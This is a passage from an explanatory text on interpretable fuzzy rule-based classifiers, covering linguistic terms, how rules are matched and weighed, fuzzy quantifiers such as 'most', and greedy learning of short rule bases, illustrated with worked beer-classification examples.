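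When no expert is available, a program can set the terms from the data. In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025), "low" applies fully to the lowest quarter of the values and fades to zero at the median, while "high" starts at the median and applies fully to the top quarter. "Medium" lies between them. These terms do not form a strong partition, since a value halfway between the first quartile and the median is fully "medium" and also half "low". The terms also depend on the sample, so a brown beer could have a "low" colour if most of the beers in the sample were stouts.

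The position of the terms can also affect accuracy. When the same researchers replaced these terms with ones chosen to separate the classes, accuracy on the Ring dataset rose from 59.9 to 83.7 per cent. On five other datasets, it changed by less than two percentage points.

### How well a rule fits

Here are two rules, made up for illustration:

- If the colour is amber and the bitterness is medium-high, the beer is an IPA.
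- If the colour is straw and the bitterness is low-medium, the beer is a lager.

The beer satisfies each condition to some degree. The classifier combines the degrees of the conditions joined by "and", usually by taking the lowest or multiplying them. The result is the rule's matching degree.

| Rule | Colour condition | Bitterness condition | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
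| Lager | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The minimum is easier to explain than the product because it is the degree of the worst-fitting condition. The IPA rule matches to a degree of 0.59 because the beer is amber to a degree of 0.59, and a slightly higher bitterness would not change the result. With the product, every condition that fits imperfectly lowers the result.

For any beer between the peaks of these terms, the two methods agree on which rule fits better, and the IPA rule wins exactly when the degrees of "amber" and "medium-high" add up to more than 1. The methods can disagree when rules have different lengths. If the lager rule were just "if the bitterness is low-medium, the beer is a lager", it would match to 0.38 by either method. The IPA rule would beat it with the minimum, at 0.59, but narrowly lose with the product, at 0.37. Multiplication puts long rules at a disadvantage,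 since three conditions that each hold to 0.6 give a product of 0.22.

Designers use both methods. Fernández and colleagues take the minimum, while *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2025) uses the product. Readers can't tell from a rule's wording which method a classifier uses, so anyone recomputing its output has to look this up.

### Choosing the class

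In a single-winner decision, the best-matching rule sets the class, so the example beer is classified as an IPA. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues describe this as the usual method. They note that using several rules makes a system harder to interpret because each decision then depends on all of them.

Even one winning rule is not the whole reason, because it wins only if no other rule fits better. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues give an example with two numerical attributes and three rules, one for each class:

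- If the first attribute is low, the class is 0.
- If the second attribute is high, the class is 1.
- If the first attribute is high, the class is 2.

These rules are about as short as rules can be, but to predict the class, a reader has to compare how low one attribute is with how high the other is. A case with the values 4 and 2 is "low" on the first attribute to degree 0.25 and "high" on the second to degree 0.30, so it belongs to class 1. If the second value drops to 1.8, its degree of "high" falls to 0.23 and the class becomes 0, although the same words still describe the case. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues write out the comparison in an equivalent set of six crisp rules, and suggest that the three fuzzy rules alone might confuse an expert.

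Rules can also carry weights. Navarro, Wagner and Aickelin (2016), in *Applying Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Rule Based Classifiers Through a Cluster-Based Class Representation*, distinguish rules that name only a class, rules that also give a degree of certainty for that class, and rules that give a degree of certainty for every class. To calculate the certainty, they add up the degrees to which all the training cases match the rule, then find what share of the total comes from cases of the class in question. If the total were 50 and IPAs accounted for 30 of it, the IPA rule would have a weight of 0.6.

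The classifier multiplies each rule's matching degree by the rule's weight before comparing the rules. Suppose the IPA rule has a weight of 0.6 and the original lager rule has a weight of 1. With the minimum, the IPA rule now scores 0.36 and the lager rule 0.38, so the classifier labels the beer a lager even though the words of the IPA rule describe it better. A reader who sees only the words would expect IPA. The weights therefore have to appear next to the rules, and the reader has to multiply the matching degrees by them.

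In an additive decision, every rule that matches contributes to the result. The score of a class is the sum of the weighted matching degrees of its rules:

score(class) = Σ weight of the rule for that class × matching degree of the rule

The classifier chooses the class with the highest score. With only the two original rules and equal weights, the scores are the matching degrees, so the decision doesn't change. Adding a third made-up rule, "if the colour is amber and the bitterness is low-medium, the beer is a lager", can change it. The beer matches this rule to degree 0.38 with the minimum and 0.22 with the product. Summing the minimum degrees for each class gives lager 0.75, which is higher than IPA's score, even though the beer fits the IPA rule better than either lager rule.

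One lager rule covers straw beers with low-medium bitterness, and the other covers amber beers with the same bitterness. Whether the classifier treats these two rules like the single rule "if the bitterness is low-medium, the beer is a lager" depends on the arithmetic, even for a beer that is partly straw, partly amber and no other colour. Read as ordinary sentences, the two versions seem equivalent for such a beer.

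| | IPA | Lager, as one rule | Lager, as two rules (single-winner) | Lager, as two rules (additive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Splitting the lager rule has no effect if the classifier uses the minimum with a single winner. It also has no effect if the classifier adds up products, because the degrees of "straw" and "amber" add up to 1. However, if the classifier adds up minimum degrees, the split counts the low-medium bitterness twice and changes the beer from an IPA to a lager. If it uses products with a single winner, the split changes the beer from a lager to an IPA.

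An additive decision also gives the reader more to follow, because they have to know the matching degree, weight and class of every rule that matches. With a strong partition, each measurement can belong to two terms, so a beer with three attributes can match up to eight rules that each use all three. *A Study on Multi-Class Online Fuzzy Classifiers for Dynamic Environments* (2026) acknowledges that people can't check every rule in a large rule base, and proposes showing only the rules with the largest weights as representatives of their classes. These rules give a reasonable overview of the classifier, but they may not explain a particular decision, since they may hardly match the case.

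Fernández and colleagues use an additive decision and explain each result with one or more rules, chosen by how much they contributed to it. In their example, one rule for Stout requires brown colour and standard strength, and another requires black colour and session strength, the weakest of the four strength terms. The explanation merges them into "a Brown/Black color and a Session/Standard Strength". This is shorter, but the reader can no longer tell which colour goes with which strength.

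Either method can leave a case undecided when two classes tie or no rule matches. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) describes the common practice of choosing a class at random in both situations. Casalino and colleagues mention that a classifier can instead refuse to classify a case that no rule covers, which seems preferable if someone has to explain the decision.

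### Keeping the words meaningful

Nothing in the mathematics connects a membership function to its name. If a designer swapped the names "straw" and "amber" everywhere, the classifier would sort every beer as before, but its rules would mislead readers. Designers therefore constrain the terms, and Alonso and colleagues collect the most widely used constraints.

Some of these apply to a single term. At least one value should belong to the term fully, because a word that never quite fits anything is an odd description. The degree of membership should change without jumps as the value increases, and it should not fall and then rise again. If beers with colours of 8 and 12 are both somewhat amber, a beer with a colour of 10 can't be less amber than both.

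Other constraints apply to the whole set of terms for an attribute. There should be few enough terms to remember, usually three to five and at most nine, a limit based on psychological research on memory. Every value should belong clearly to at least one term (coverage). The terms should also be distinct, since people expect different words to mean different things. Coverage and distinctness conflict, because moving terms apart makes them more distinct but leaves the values between them poorly described. A common compromise is to let neighbouring terms cross at a membership degree of 0.5, as they always do in a strong partition.

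The sets have to follow the order of the words, so that "low" comes before "medium" and "medium" before "high". A term should also peak at any value with a special meaning, such as the freezing point of water or normal body temperature on a temperature scale.

Terms that satisfy all these constraints at first can stop satisfying them during training, when a program shifts the sets to gain accuracy. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) describes several safeguards. One limits how far neighbouring sets may overlap and requires a minimum level of coverage. Another adds penalties for poor coverage and indistinct terms to the error that the program minimizes. A third measures how much each set's position, shape and area have changed from the original, so that "amber" cannot gradually come to mean something else.

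For the rule base, Alonso and colleagues recommend that few rules apply to a case at once, and that at least one matches it to a reasonable degree, usually 0.5. If the best match is much weaker, it is hard to justify the decision by pointing to the rule. With the same words and measurements, the example beer reaches 0.59 using the minimum, which meets this threshold, but only 0.37 using the product. Casalino and colleagues show that 0.5 also matters for unweighted rules that use the same attributes, with strong partitions, the minimum and a single winning rule. If one of these rules matches a case to a degree above 0.5, changing the steepness of the sets' edges cannot change the case's class, as long as the crossing points stay fixed.

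A set of terms can meet every formal criterion and still not match what people mean by the words. The bitterness terms are few, distinct and ordered, and they cover the whole scale. But "high" peaks at the top of the scale, at 250 units, presumably because the data include a beer that bitter. A beer with 100 units, which most drinkers would find very bitter, is therefore "medium-high" to a degree of 0.71 and "high" to a degree of only 0.29. "High" fits better than "medium-high" only above 145 units. An explanation that called the 100-unit beer medium-high would be consistent with the classifier's definitions but would mislead a drinker.

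The word lacks cointension here, a match with what drinkers mean by it. Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, apply the idea to whole classifiers. They compare the explicit meaning of the rules, which the numbers determine, with the implicit meaning that a reader takes from the words. Because the implicit meaning is hard to measure directly, they assume that readers expect rules to obey ordinary logic. They simplify the rule base as if its rules were plain logical statements, then check whether the simplified version classifies about as well as the original.

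The logical reading is a fair guide to the classifier if performance stays about the same. If performance changes a lot, readers who reason from the words will reach conclusions that differ from the classifier's output. The split lager rule shows on a small scale how this can happen. Mencar and colleagues tested several existing classifiers that different programs had learned from a well-known dataset. Some failed the test despite counting as interpretable by structural measures such as rule complexity.

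This result is serious for the field because measures that simply count features such as rules and conditions are by far the most popular, according to Alonso and colleagues. Mencar and colleagues' test goes further, but it checks the logic of the rules, not whether "medium-high" is the right word for 100 units. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025) asked users about criteria from the literature and found that some made rule bases considerably easier to interpret, while others mattered less than expected.

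### When people disagree about a word

Cointension assumes that a word has one meaning for the fuzzy set to match, but even researchers who work with the same 400 beers sometimes define the same word differently. Stepin and colleagues put the change from "brown" to "black" at a colour of 29, while Fernández and colleagues put it at 34.5. A beer with a colour of 31 is therefore black in the first study and brown to a degree of 0.67 in the second.

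Jerry Mendel, an engineer who has long worked on fuzzy systems, made this problem prominent in 1999 by observing that words mean different things to different people. According to *Interval Probabilistic Fuzzy WordNet* (2021), he later distinguished disagreement between people from one person's uncertainty about, for example, where "amber" begins.

In *Exploring Differences in Interpretation of Words Essential in Medical Expert-Patient Communication*, Navarro, Wagner and colleagues (2016) measured how much people disagree about the meaning of phrases in a questionnaire on recovery from surgery for sarcoma, a type of cancer. Patients rate the difficulty of everyday activities with one of five phrases, from "not at all difficult" to "impossible to do". For each phrase, 12 surgeons, 12 physiotherapists and 12 patients drew an ellipse around the part of a scale they thought it covered. A wide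 ellipse meant that the person was unsure.

The researchers turned the answers into fuzzy sets by setting each point's membership degree to the share of people whose ellipse includes it. For example, if one person marks 3 to 5 and another marks 4 to 7, the points from 4 to 5 have a degree of 1 and the rest of the marked range has a degree of 0.5. To compare the sets of two groups, they added up the lower of the two degrees at each point and divided the total by the sum of the higher degrees. Identical sets score 1, and sets that do not overlap score 0.

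The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.75. The lowest was between surgeons and physiotherapists for "not at all difficult", which might seem hard to interpret differently. These two professions also had the lowest score for three of the other four phrases, so the differences were not only between experts and patients. For "a little bit difficult", the physiotherapists' set nearly split into two peaks, as if the phrase had two meanings. Navarro and colleagues caution that their sample is too small for firm conclusions. Two random groups of 12 surgeons would also score below 1, so part of the difference may be chance.

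Averaging everyone's answers into one fuzzy set gives a single degree for each value, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.5 means that everyone finds the word half right or that half of them reject it. Type-2 fuzzy sets, which Zadeh introduced in 1975, keep some of this uncertainty by making the membership degree itself fuzzy. Researchers most often use a simpler version, the interval type-2 fuzzy set. It has a lower and an upper membership function, so a beer might be amber to a degree between 0.47 and 0.72.

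Researchers can build these sets from surveys in which people mark the range of each word on a scale from 0 to 10. *An Interval Type-2 Version of Bayes Theorem* (2025) explains that they usually remove invalid answers first, since some participants are careless or deliberately give nonsense. They should do this carefully, because an unusual answer may also be what someone means by the word.

The example beer shows what the intervals add. Suppose that people agree on the shape of each triangle but place the colour words up to 1 unit higher or lower on the scale, and the bitterness words up to 2 units higher or lower. With the minimum, the matching degrees become

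| Rule | One meaning for each word | Varying meanings |
|---|---|---|
| IPA | 0.59 | 0.47 to 0.72 |
| Lager | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.53 |

To pick one class, the classifier that Navarro, Wagner and Aickelin built chooses the class whose interval has the highest midpoint. Here the midpoints are the same as before, 0.59 for IPA and 0.38 for lager, so the beer is still an IPA. But the intervals now overlap. For a person who places all the colour words 1 unit higher and all the bitterness words 2 units higher, the beer would match the lager rule to degree 0.53 and the IPA rule to only 0.47. Ordinary fuzzy sets would not have shown that the decision depends on whose definitions of the words the classifier uses.

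The disadvantage is that every condition now has two degrees, which can make the calculation hard to relate to the words. D'Alterio, Garibaldi and John, in *Constrained Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Classification Systems for Explainable AI (XAI)*, attribute much of this difficulty to a step that reduces the result to an interval. The standard method considers every curve that fits between the lower and upper functions, including jagged ones that nobody would draw for a word like "medium". Their method considers only copies of the original set shifted left or right, like the triangles in the beer example. Each end of the interval then comes from sets with a recognisable shape and from identifiable rules.

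They apply this to a classifier that recommends for or against chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery. It places its recommendation on a scale where "no", "maybe" and "yes" are themselves fuzzy terms. For one patient, the result is the interval from 49.16 to 52.2, and its midpoint falls under "maybe". The explanation lists the same three rules twice, once for the lower end of the interval and once for the upper end, with different degrees. For example, the patient counts as "old" to a degree between 0.5 and 0.6, so one list uses 0.6 and the other uses 0.5. An ordinary fuzzy classifier would need only one list, with one degree for each condition.

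Restricting the shapes did not reduce accuracy. Both methods agreed with the doctors' recommendations in 72.29 per cent of cases. On a second task, diagnosing thyroid disease, the restricted method scored 88.84 per cent and the standard one 88.37 per cent. D'Alterio and colleagues had not yet asked any users whether the longer explanations help them.

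## Rules that use quantifiers such as "most" and "few"

A rule that joins its conditions with "and" fails as soon as one of them fails. For example, a made-up rule for stout might have four conditions: black colour, medium-high bitterness, standard strength and a roasted aroma. Suppose a beer satisfies them to degrees of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. With either the minimum or the product, its matching degree is 0, so the rule plays no part in the decision, even though three of the four conditions fit the beer reasonably well. The taster may simply have missed the aroma because of a cold.

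A rule that requires all its conditions to hold misses more cases as it gets longer. Suppose a rule has ten crisp conditions, each of which holds for 95 per cent of stouts, independently of the others. All ten then hold for only 60 per cent of stouts, but at least eight hold for 99 per cent. A designer can therefore make the rule more tolerant by requiring only that most of the conditions hold. "Most" and "few" are fuzzy quantifiers, which hold to a degree that depends on a proportion or count.

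A rule with a quantifier can also replace many ordinary rules. For example, "at least seven of these ten conditions hold" replaces 120 rules with seven conditions each. However, the rule does not show which conditions a particular beer meets, so an explanation of one decision has to list them. The designer can keep an indispensable condition separate, as in "if the colour is black and most of the following hold".

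### Zadeh's model

Zadeh (1983), in *A computational approach to fuzzy quantifiers in natural languages*, set out a simple way to calculate how far such a statement holds. One averages the membership degrees, then applies a function that gives the degree to which the quantifier fits each proportion. For the beer above, the average is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.6. If "most" has a degree of 0 up to a proportion of 0.3 and rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.8, the rule's matching degree is

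most(0.6) = (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6

It is a coincidence that the average and the result are the same. An average of 0.7 would give 0.8.

The function for "few" falls as the proportion rises. It might be 1 up to a proportion of 0.2 and reach 0 at 0.5. A patient with an average degree of 0.3 over a list of warning signs would then have "few" of them to a degree of 0.67. For quantifiers that refer to a number, such as "about ten", Zadeh's model uses the sum of the degrees instead of their average.

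"Most", like "amber", can be defined in different ways. *Fuzzy Quantifier-Based Fuzzy Rough Sets* (Theerens and Cornelis) suggests an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 at a proportion of 0.3 to 1 at 0.9. *Fuzzy quantification for linguistic data analysis and data mining* (Díaz-Hermida and Vidal, 2018) uses a curve that rises from 0 at 0.7 to 1 at 0.9. The stout rule would match the beer to a degree of 0.5 with the first curve, but not at all with the second. A starting point of 0.3 seems low, since few English speakers would say that 40 per cent is "most" to any degree.

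### Conditions, past measurements and cases

In the stout rule, "most" refers to the rule's conditions. A quantifier can also refer to a series of measurements of one attribute, as in "the temperature was low for most of the last few minutes", so that one odd reading has little effect. Díaz-Hermida and Vidal apply this to world oil production, with the statement that in most of the last five years, production fell or grew only slightly. All the terms are fuzzy. "The last five years" counts the five most recent years fully and earlier years less, reaching zero by the eighth. Growth counts fully as slight up to 1 per cent a year and not at all above 4 per cent. The statement passed their threshold of 0.8 for 1995, for example.

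Díaz-Hermida and Vidal also describe how Rodríguez-Fdez, Mucientes and Bugarín used quantifiers in rules that control mobile robots. A robot's laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles along many beams, and no single beam matters much. A rule with a quantifier can cover a group of beams in one condition, such as "most of the distances on the right are short". A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, learned the rules one at a time. These rules set an output such as a speed, but Díaz-Hermida and Vidal point out that rules of the same form could be used for classification.

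Finally, a quantifier can refer to the cases in the data, as in "most stouts are black". This statement does not classify any beer. It is a linguistic summary, a sentence that describes a dataset in words. For a statement of the form "Q A's are B's", Zadeh's model gives the degree

Q( Σ min(A(x), B(x)) / Σ A(x) )

where both sums run over all the cases x. The fraction is the share of the A's that are also B's. If four stouts are black to degrees of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the share is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8, and "most stouts are black" is true to degree 1 with the straight-line "most".

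The formula also works if A is fuzzy. Suppose three beers are strong to degrees of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 and black to degrees of 0.8, 0.9 and 0. The share of strong beers that are black is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0) / 1.7 = 0.76, so "most strong beers are black" holds to degree 0.93. The third beer is not black at all, but it lowers the result only slightly because it is strong only to degree 0.2.

A similar formula, which Theerens and Cornelis say is common in practice, evaluates a slightly different sentence: "for most cases, if the case is an A, it is a B." Every case that is not an A counts as support for it. Theerens and Cornelis give the example "for most people in the world, if they are Belgian, they are not Belgian", which the formula makes almost completely true because very few people are Belgian. In the same way, if a dataset of 100 beers included ten stouts, the other 90 beers would support "most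 stouts are pale" even if every stout were black.

To summarise a dataset, a program can try every combination of a quantifier and a linguistic term and keep those that fit best. Díaz-Hermida and Vidal show the results for a month of temperatures:

| April temperatures | Quantifiers that fit, and to what degree |
|---|---|
| very low | nearly none (1) |
| low | a few (0.72), several (0.28) |
| warm | many (0.72), several (0.28) |
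| hot | nearly none (1) |
| very hot | nearly none (1) |

A suitable summary is that many temperatures were warm and a few were low. Díaz-Hermida and Vidal suggest reporting that no quantifier is adequate if none fits well or several fit about equally well. They also propose using quantified statements to find exceptions. For example, if nearly all of an energy company's clients used more power in the morning than in the afternoon on most days, the company could look for the clients who did not.

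### Why adding up degrees can mislead

Zadeh's model counts by adding degrees of membership, so several weak matches can count as much as one strong match. Ten people who are each tall to a degree of 0.1 count as one tall person. The model therefore treats "at least one in ten of them is tall" as completely true, although nobody in the group is close to tall.

Knoll and Glöckner, in *Fuzzy quantifiers*, use satellite images from a weather database to demonstrate the problem. In one image, clouds cover about a tenth of southern Germany. In another, the whole region is cloudy to degree 0.1, so it is almost clear. Zadeh's model makes "about 10 per cent of southern Germany is cloudy" completely true of both. Knoll and Glöckner object that anyone who says this about the second image should be able to point to the cloudy tenth, but no part of the region is cloudier than the rest.

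If ten conditions of a rule each hold to degree 0.8, "most of them hold" is true to degree 1, although none holds fully. This is arguably a smaller fault in a classifier than in a summary. A classifier mainly uses the matching degree to compare rules, and ten fairly good fits may well be strong evidence for a class. People will read a summary as a report of the facts, so it has to be true as a sentence.

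A quantifier with a sharp threshold can make a statement switch from false to true after a small change in the data. Knoll and Glöckner show two very similar images, and "at least 60 per cent of southern Germany is cloudy" is completely false for one and completely true for the other. Giving the quantifier a gradual slope would remove the jump, but they reject this because "at least 60 per cent" would lose its literal meaning.

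### Other ways to count

Ronald Yager's ordered weighted average avoids the false count of tall people. It sorts the degrees from highest to lowest and gives each position a weight. With n degrees, the weight of the i-th highest is

wᵢ = Q(i/n) − Q((i − 1)/n)

For one, two, three and four conditions out of four, the straight-line "most" has degrees of 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1. The weights are the increases from one to the next: 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The stout rule therefore matches the beer to

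0 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.62

Zadeh also proposed the FG-count, which uses the i-th highest degree among the n conditions as the degree to which at least i of them hold. For each i, it takes the lower of this degree and Q(i/n), and the rule matches to the highest of the results. For the beer, the results are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so the rule matches to 0.6.

Díaz-Hermida and Vidal describe two further methods. The first sets a cut-off, counts the conditions whose degree of truth is at or above it, and applies the quantifier to that count. It repeats this for every cut-off between 0 and 1 and averages the results. The second treats each degree as the independent probability that its condition is true, and averages the quantifier's result over all possible combinations of true and false conditions.

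| Method | Stout rule: "most conditions hold" | Ten people tall to 0.1: "at least one in ten is tall" |
|---|---|---|
| Adding degrees | 0.60 | 1 |
| Ordered weighted average | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| FG-count | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Cut-offs | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Probabilities | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The choice of method has little effect on the stout rule but a large effect on the example of the ten people. Treating degrees as probabilities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because if ten people each have a 10 per cent chance of counting as tall, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them does.

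These methods are harder to follow than a plain average. Checking the ordered weighted average requires sorting the degrees and working out a weight for each position, and the probabilistic method has 1,024 combinations for ten conditions. But the ordered weighted average is very easy to check if the quantifier is "at least three of the four", because all the weight goes on the third-highest degree, which is 0.6 for the beer. The explanation can then be that at least three conditions hold to degree 0.6, because the third-best condition does. A designer who wants tolerant rules that people can recompute might therefore prefer "at least three of these four" to "most of these".

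The methods also differ in what they can express. In their basic forms, the ordered weighted average and the FG-count require a quantifier whose value rises with the proportion, which excludes "few". The basic FG-count also cannot handle statements that relate two sets, such as "most stouts are black". Yager extended his method to such statements, but Knoll and Glöckner found that its result for "at least 60 per cent of southern Germany is cloudy" depends partly on clouds over the north. The extended method also ranked an image in which the statement was false above one in which it was true.

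They found another inconsistency in how the extended method handles "less than 60 per cent". One can rephrase "less than 60 per cent are cloudy" as "not at least 60 per cent are cloudy" or as "more than 40 per cent are not cloudy", and the method gives the two versions different degrees. This is a serious fault in a model meant to be read by people, since readers will switch between equivalent sentences without noticing.

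In Glöckner's own solution, the designer defines a quantifier only for ordinary sets, where "at least 60 per cent" is easy to state. A general procedure then extends the definition to fuzzy sets, and this procedure must satisfy a list of conditions, such as consistency under negation. Díaz-Hermida and Vidal follow this approach because definitions for ordinary sets are easier to write and interpret. The probabilistic method satisfies Glöckner's conditions, so the conditions alone do not rule out a degree of 0.65 for the ten people.

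### Tolerating exceptions among similar cases

Quantifiers can also make attribute selection less sensitive to errors. In fuzzy-rough selection, a beer certainly belongs to a style only to the extent that all similar beers have that style, so one mislabelled beer among them can make the result wrong. Theerens and Cornelis propose replacing "all" with a quantifier such as "most".

Suppose an IPA has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 to three other IPAs, and 0.9 to an IPA mislabelled as Lager. With "all", the first IPA's degree of certain membership is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With "most" and Zadeh's formula, the share of similar beers that are labelled IPA is 3.6 / 4.5 = 0.8, and the degree rises to 1.

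But many small degrees can again add up to a large total. If the data also contain 90 lagers that each have a similarity of only 0.1 to the IPA, they add 9 to the total. The share falls to 3.6 / 13.5 = 0.27 and the degree to 0, although none of these lagers is much like the IPA.

An established model, vaguely quantified fuzzy rough sets, uses this kind of calculation. Theerens and Cornelis (2022), in *Fuzzy Rough Sets Based on Fuzzy Quantification*, conclude that it has theoretical flaws and does not perform as well as it should. They instead recommend a model that builds on Yager's work. In their classification tests, the recommended model significantly improved on the older one and was competitive with a popular model that uses ordered weighted averages.

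The quantifier can also account for how reliable the data are. For example, if patients' records come from hospitals whose tests differ in accuracy, the rule can require that most of the reliable similar cases belong to the class.

### Learning rules with quantifiers

*Modifying weighted fuzzy subsethood-based rule models with fuzzy quantifiers* (Rasmani and Shen, 2004) replaces the numerical weights in learned rules with quantifiers. *A quantifier-based fuzzy classification system for breast cancer patients*, by Soria, Garibaldi and colleagues, explains the procedure. For each class and each linguistic term, the program calculates the share of the class that the term describes, using the same fraction as in "most stouts are black". If the four stouts above are black to degrees of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and brown to degrees of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the shares are 0.8 for "black" and 0.2 for "brown".

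An older version of the method simply kept the terms with a share above some threshold. A later one kept all the terms and weighted them by dividing each share by the highest share for that attribute, which gives 1 for "black" and 0.25 for "brown". Rasmani and Shen use these relative shares, λ, to place a quantifier between "all" and "at least one":

Q = (1 − λ) × all + λ × at least one

Here "all" is the lowest degree to which any stout fits the term, and "at least one" is the highest. For "black", Q is 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1. For "brown", it is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The program translates these numbers into words. In the notation of Soria and colleagues, the colour condition would be "colour is (almost all) black or (a little) brown". With the minimum, a completely brown beer satisfies this condition to a degree of only 0.125.

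Soria and colleagues consider such rules more readable than rules with numbers, although the computer still calculates with the numbers. The wording is strange, however, because "almost all" is supposed to indicate how common black is among stouts in the training data, not describe the beer. It is also an unreliable indicator. The most common term for an attribute always has a relative share of 1, so its quantifier depends only on the stout that fits the term best. If 40 per cent of stouts were black and every other colour were rarer, "black" could still have the quantifier "almost all".

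Soria and colleagues used the method to assign 1,073 breast cancer patients to seven tumour classes, using ten protein measurements, each "high" or "low". The final rules contain no quantifiers. They left a protein out of a class's rule if its quantifiers for "high" and "low" differed by less than a threshold, and otherwise kept the word with the larger quantifier. One class's rule, for example, requires high oestrogen receptor and low progesterone receptor, HER2 and p53. Clinicians had written their own rules for the classes, and the two sets agreed completely on these four proteins. In *Linguistic rulesets extracted from a quantifier-based fuzzy classification system*, Rasmani, Garibaldi and colleagues (2009) also found that rules from this method were consistent with those of clinicians.

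The program left 38 patients unclassified, compared with 76 in the earlier grouping that the researchers trained it on. Its agreement with that grouping was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measures how well the rules reproduce the earlier classes, mostly for the same patients the program learned from, not how well they predict anything new. In a separate group of 238 patients, 12 remained unclassified. The readable rules are only part of the system, which also leaves a patient unclassified if the two best classes are too close and belong to different families of tumour. Soria and colleagues do not publish the thresholds for this step because a company owns them.

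*Induction of Accurate and Interpretable Fuzzy Rules* (Chen, 2017) compared Rasmani and Shen's method with J48, a standard program for learning decision trees, on 12 datasets. Both methods divided each attribute the same way. With five terms per attribute, the quantified rules were more accurate on five datasets and J48 on seven. With two or three terms, the quantified rules sometimes failed badly. On a yeast protein dataset with ten classes, they were right in 14 and 10 per cent of cases, whereas always choosing the largest class would have been right in 31 per cent.

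Chen also developed a learner that chooses the quantifiers by trial and error instead of calculating λ from shares. It learns one rule per class, with at most one term for each attribute. Each condition is encoded as a single number, such as 3.7, where 3 selects the third term and 0.7 is λ. A number below 1 removes the attribute from the rule. The learner uses particle swarm optimisation, which starts with 30 random rule bases and repeatedly moves each one towards the best version it has reached and the best that any of them has reached. The search scores each rule base by how many cases of each class it finds and how many of its classifications are correct.

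The table shows the accuracy on six datasets, in per cent. QuickRules is another rule learner, which uses fuzzy-rough sets.

| Dataset | Chen, with quantifiers | Chen, without quantifiers | Rasmani and Shen | QuickRules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 74.1 | 76.2 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Breast cancer | 92.3 | 83.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| Glass | 43.2 | 39.1 | 35.1 | 44.9 |
| Haberman | 74.8 | 73.3 | 74.3 | 71.5 |
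| Iris | 91.9 | 73.3 | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| Thyroid | 87.8 | 87.3 | 93.2 | 77.2 |

Quantifiers significantly improved Chen's rules on four datasets, made no significant difference on a fifth and reduced accuracy on a sixth. Accuracy on the iris data rose by almost 19 percentage points, which is a large gain. However, the baseline classifier had only one unweighted rule per class, which left a lot of room for improvement. Quantifiers also give the search an extra number to adjust for every condition. Chen did not test the same rules with ordinary numerical weights, so the gain may come from the extra numbers rather than from anything specific to quantifiers.

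## Learning short fuzzy rule bases from data

Once each attribute has its terms, a program has to select which terms to combine into rules. It could write a rule for every combination. With m attributes and k terms for each, this full grid contains k^m rules, so its size grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The beer data have five terms for colour, four for bitterness and four for strength, so their grid has 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 rules, which is too many for most people to keep in mind. One standard test dataset describes 178 Italian wines by 13 chemical measurements. With only three terms per attribute, its grid would have 3¹³ = 1,594,323 rules, or about 9,000 for every wine.

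Rules can leave attributes out. If each rule has at most three conditions, the wine data allow 8,463 different sets of conditions, which a program can easily list. But the program also has to find rules that work well together, and there are more than 10³² ways to choose ten from that list. No program can try them all, so every learning method tries only some of them.

### Adding conditions one at a time

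RIPPER, a 1995 program for learning crisp rules, and its fuzzy successor FURIA, from 2009, both built each rule greedily, adding the most informative condition at each step without reconsidering earlier choices. According to Bollaert and colleagues, the programs kept the result short by pruning the rules, generating alternatives to each one, keeping the best alternative and adding new rules for any cases left over. On 18 datasets, FURIA needed an average of 18 rules and RIPPER 10. But FURIA's rules did not share a vocabulary. The program gave the numerical range in each condition its own sloping edges, so two rules about colour could use slightly different ranges, and neither range had to correspond to a word such as "amber".

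*A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (December 2025) applies the greedy approach to words that the designer defines beforehand. To judge a possible condition, the program measures how mixed the classes are among the cases that match the rule:

impurity(rule) = 1 − Σ (share of each class among the matching cases)²

Each case counts only to the degree that it matches the rule's conditions. Suppose the data contain two IPAs and two lagers. With no conditions, each style has a share of 0.5, and the impurity is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If the IPAs are amber to degrees of 0.9 and 0.6 and the lagers to degrees of 0.3 and 0.2, the IPAs' share of the amber beers is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Adding the condition "the colour is amber" therefore lowers the impurity to 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.375, a gain of 0.125.

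The program tries every term of every attribute the rule does not yet use and adds the term with the largest gain. It repeats this until the gains become too small or the rule reaches its maximum length. An attribute can appear only once in a rule, which prevents contradictions such as "age is high and age is low". The program also avoids conditions with "not" because they are harder to read.

The resulting rule bases had 10.4 rules on average, with 2.3 conditions per rule. They classified 76.9 per cent of cases correctly on ten datasets, compared with 81.8 per cent for CART, a standard program for learning crisp decision trees. Accuracy rose as the limit on the number of rules went from 5 to 15, but was lower at 30 than at 15. Adjusting the words to separate the classes, which helped a lot on the Ring dataset, raised average accuracy only to 79.7 per cent.

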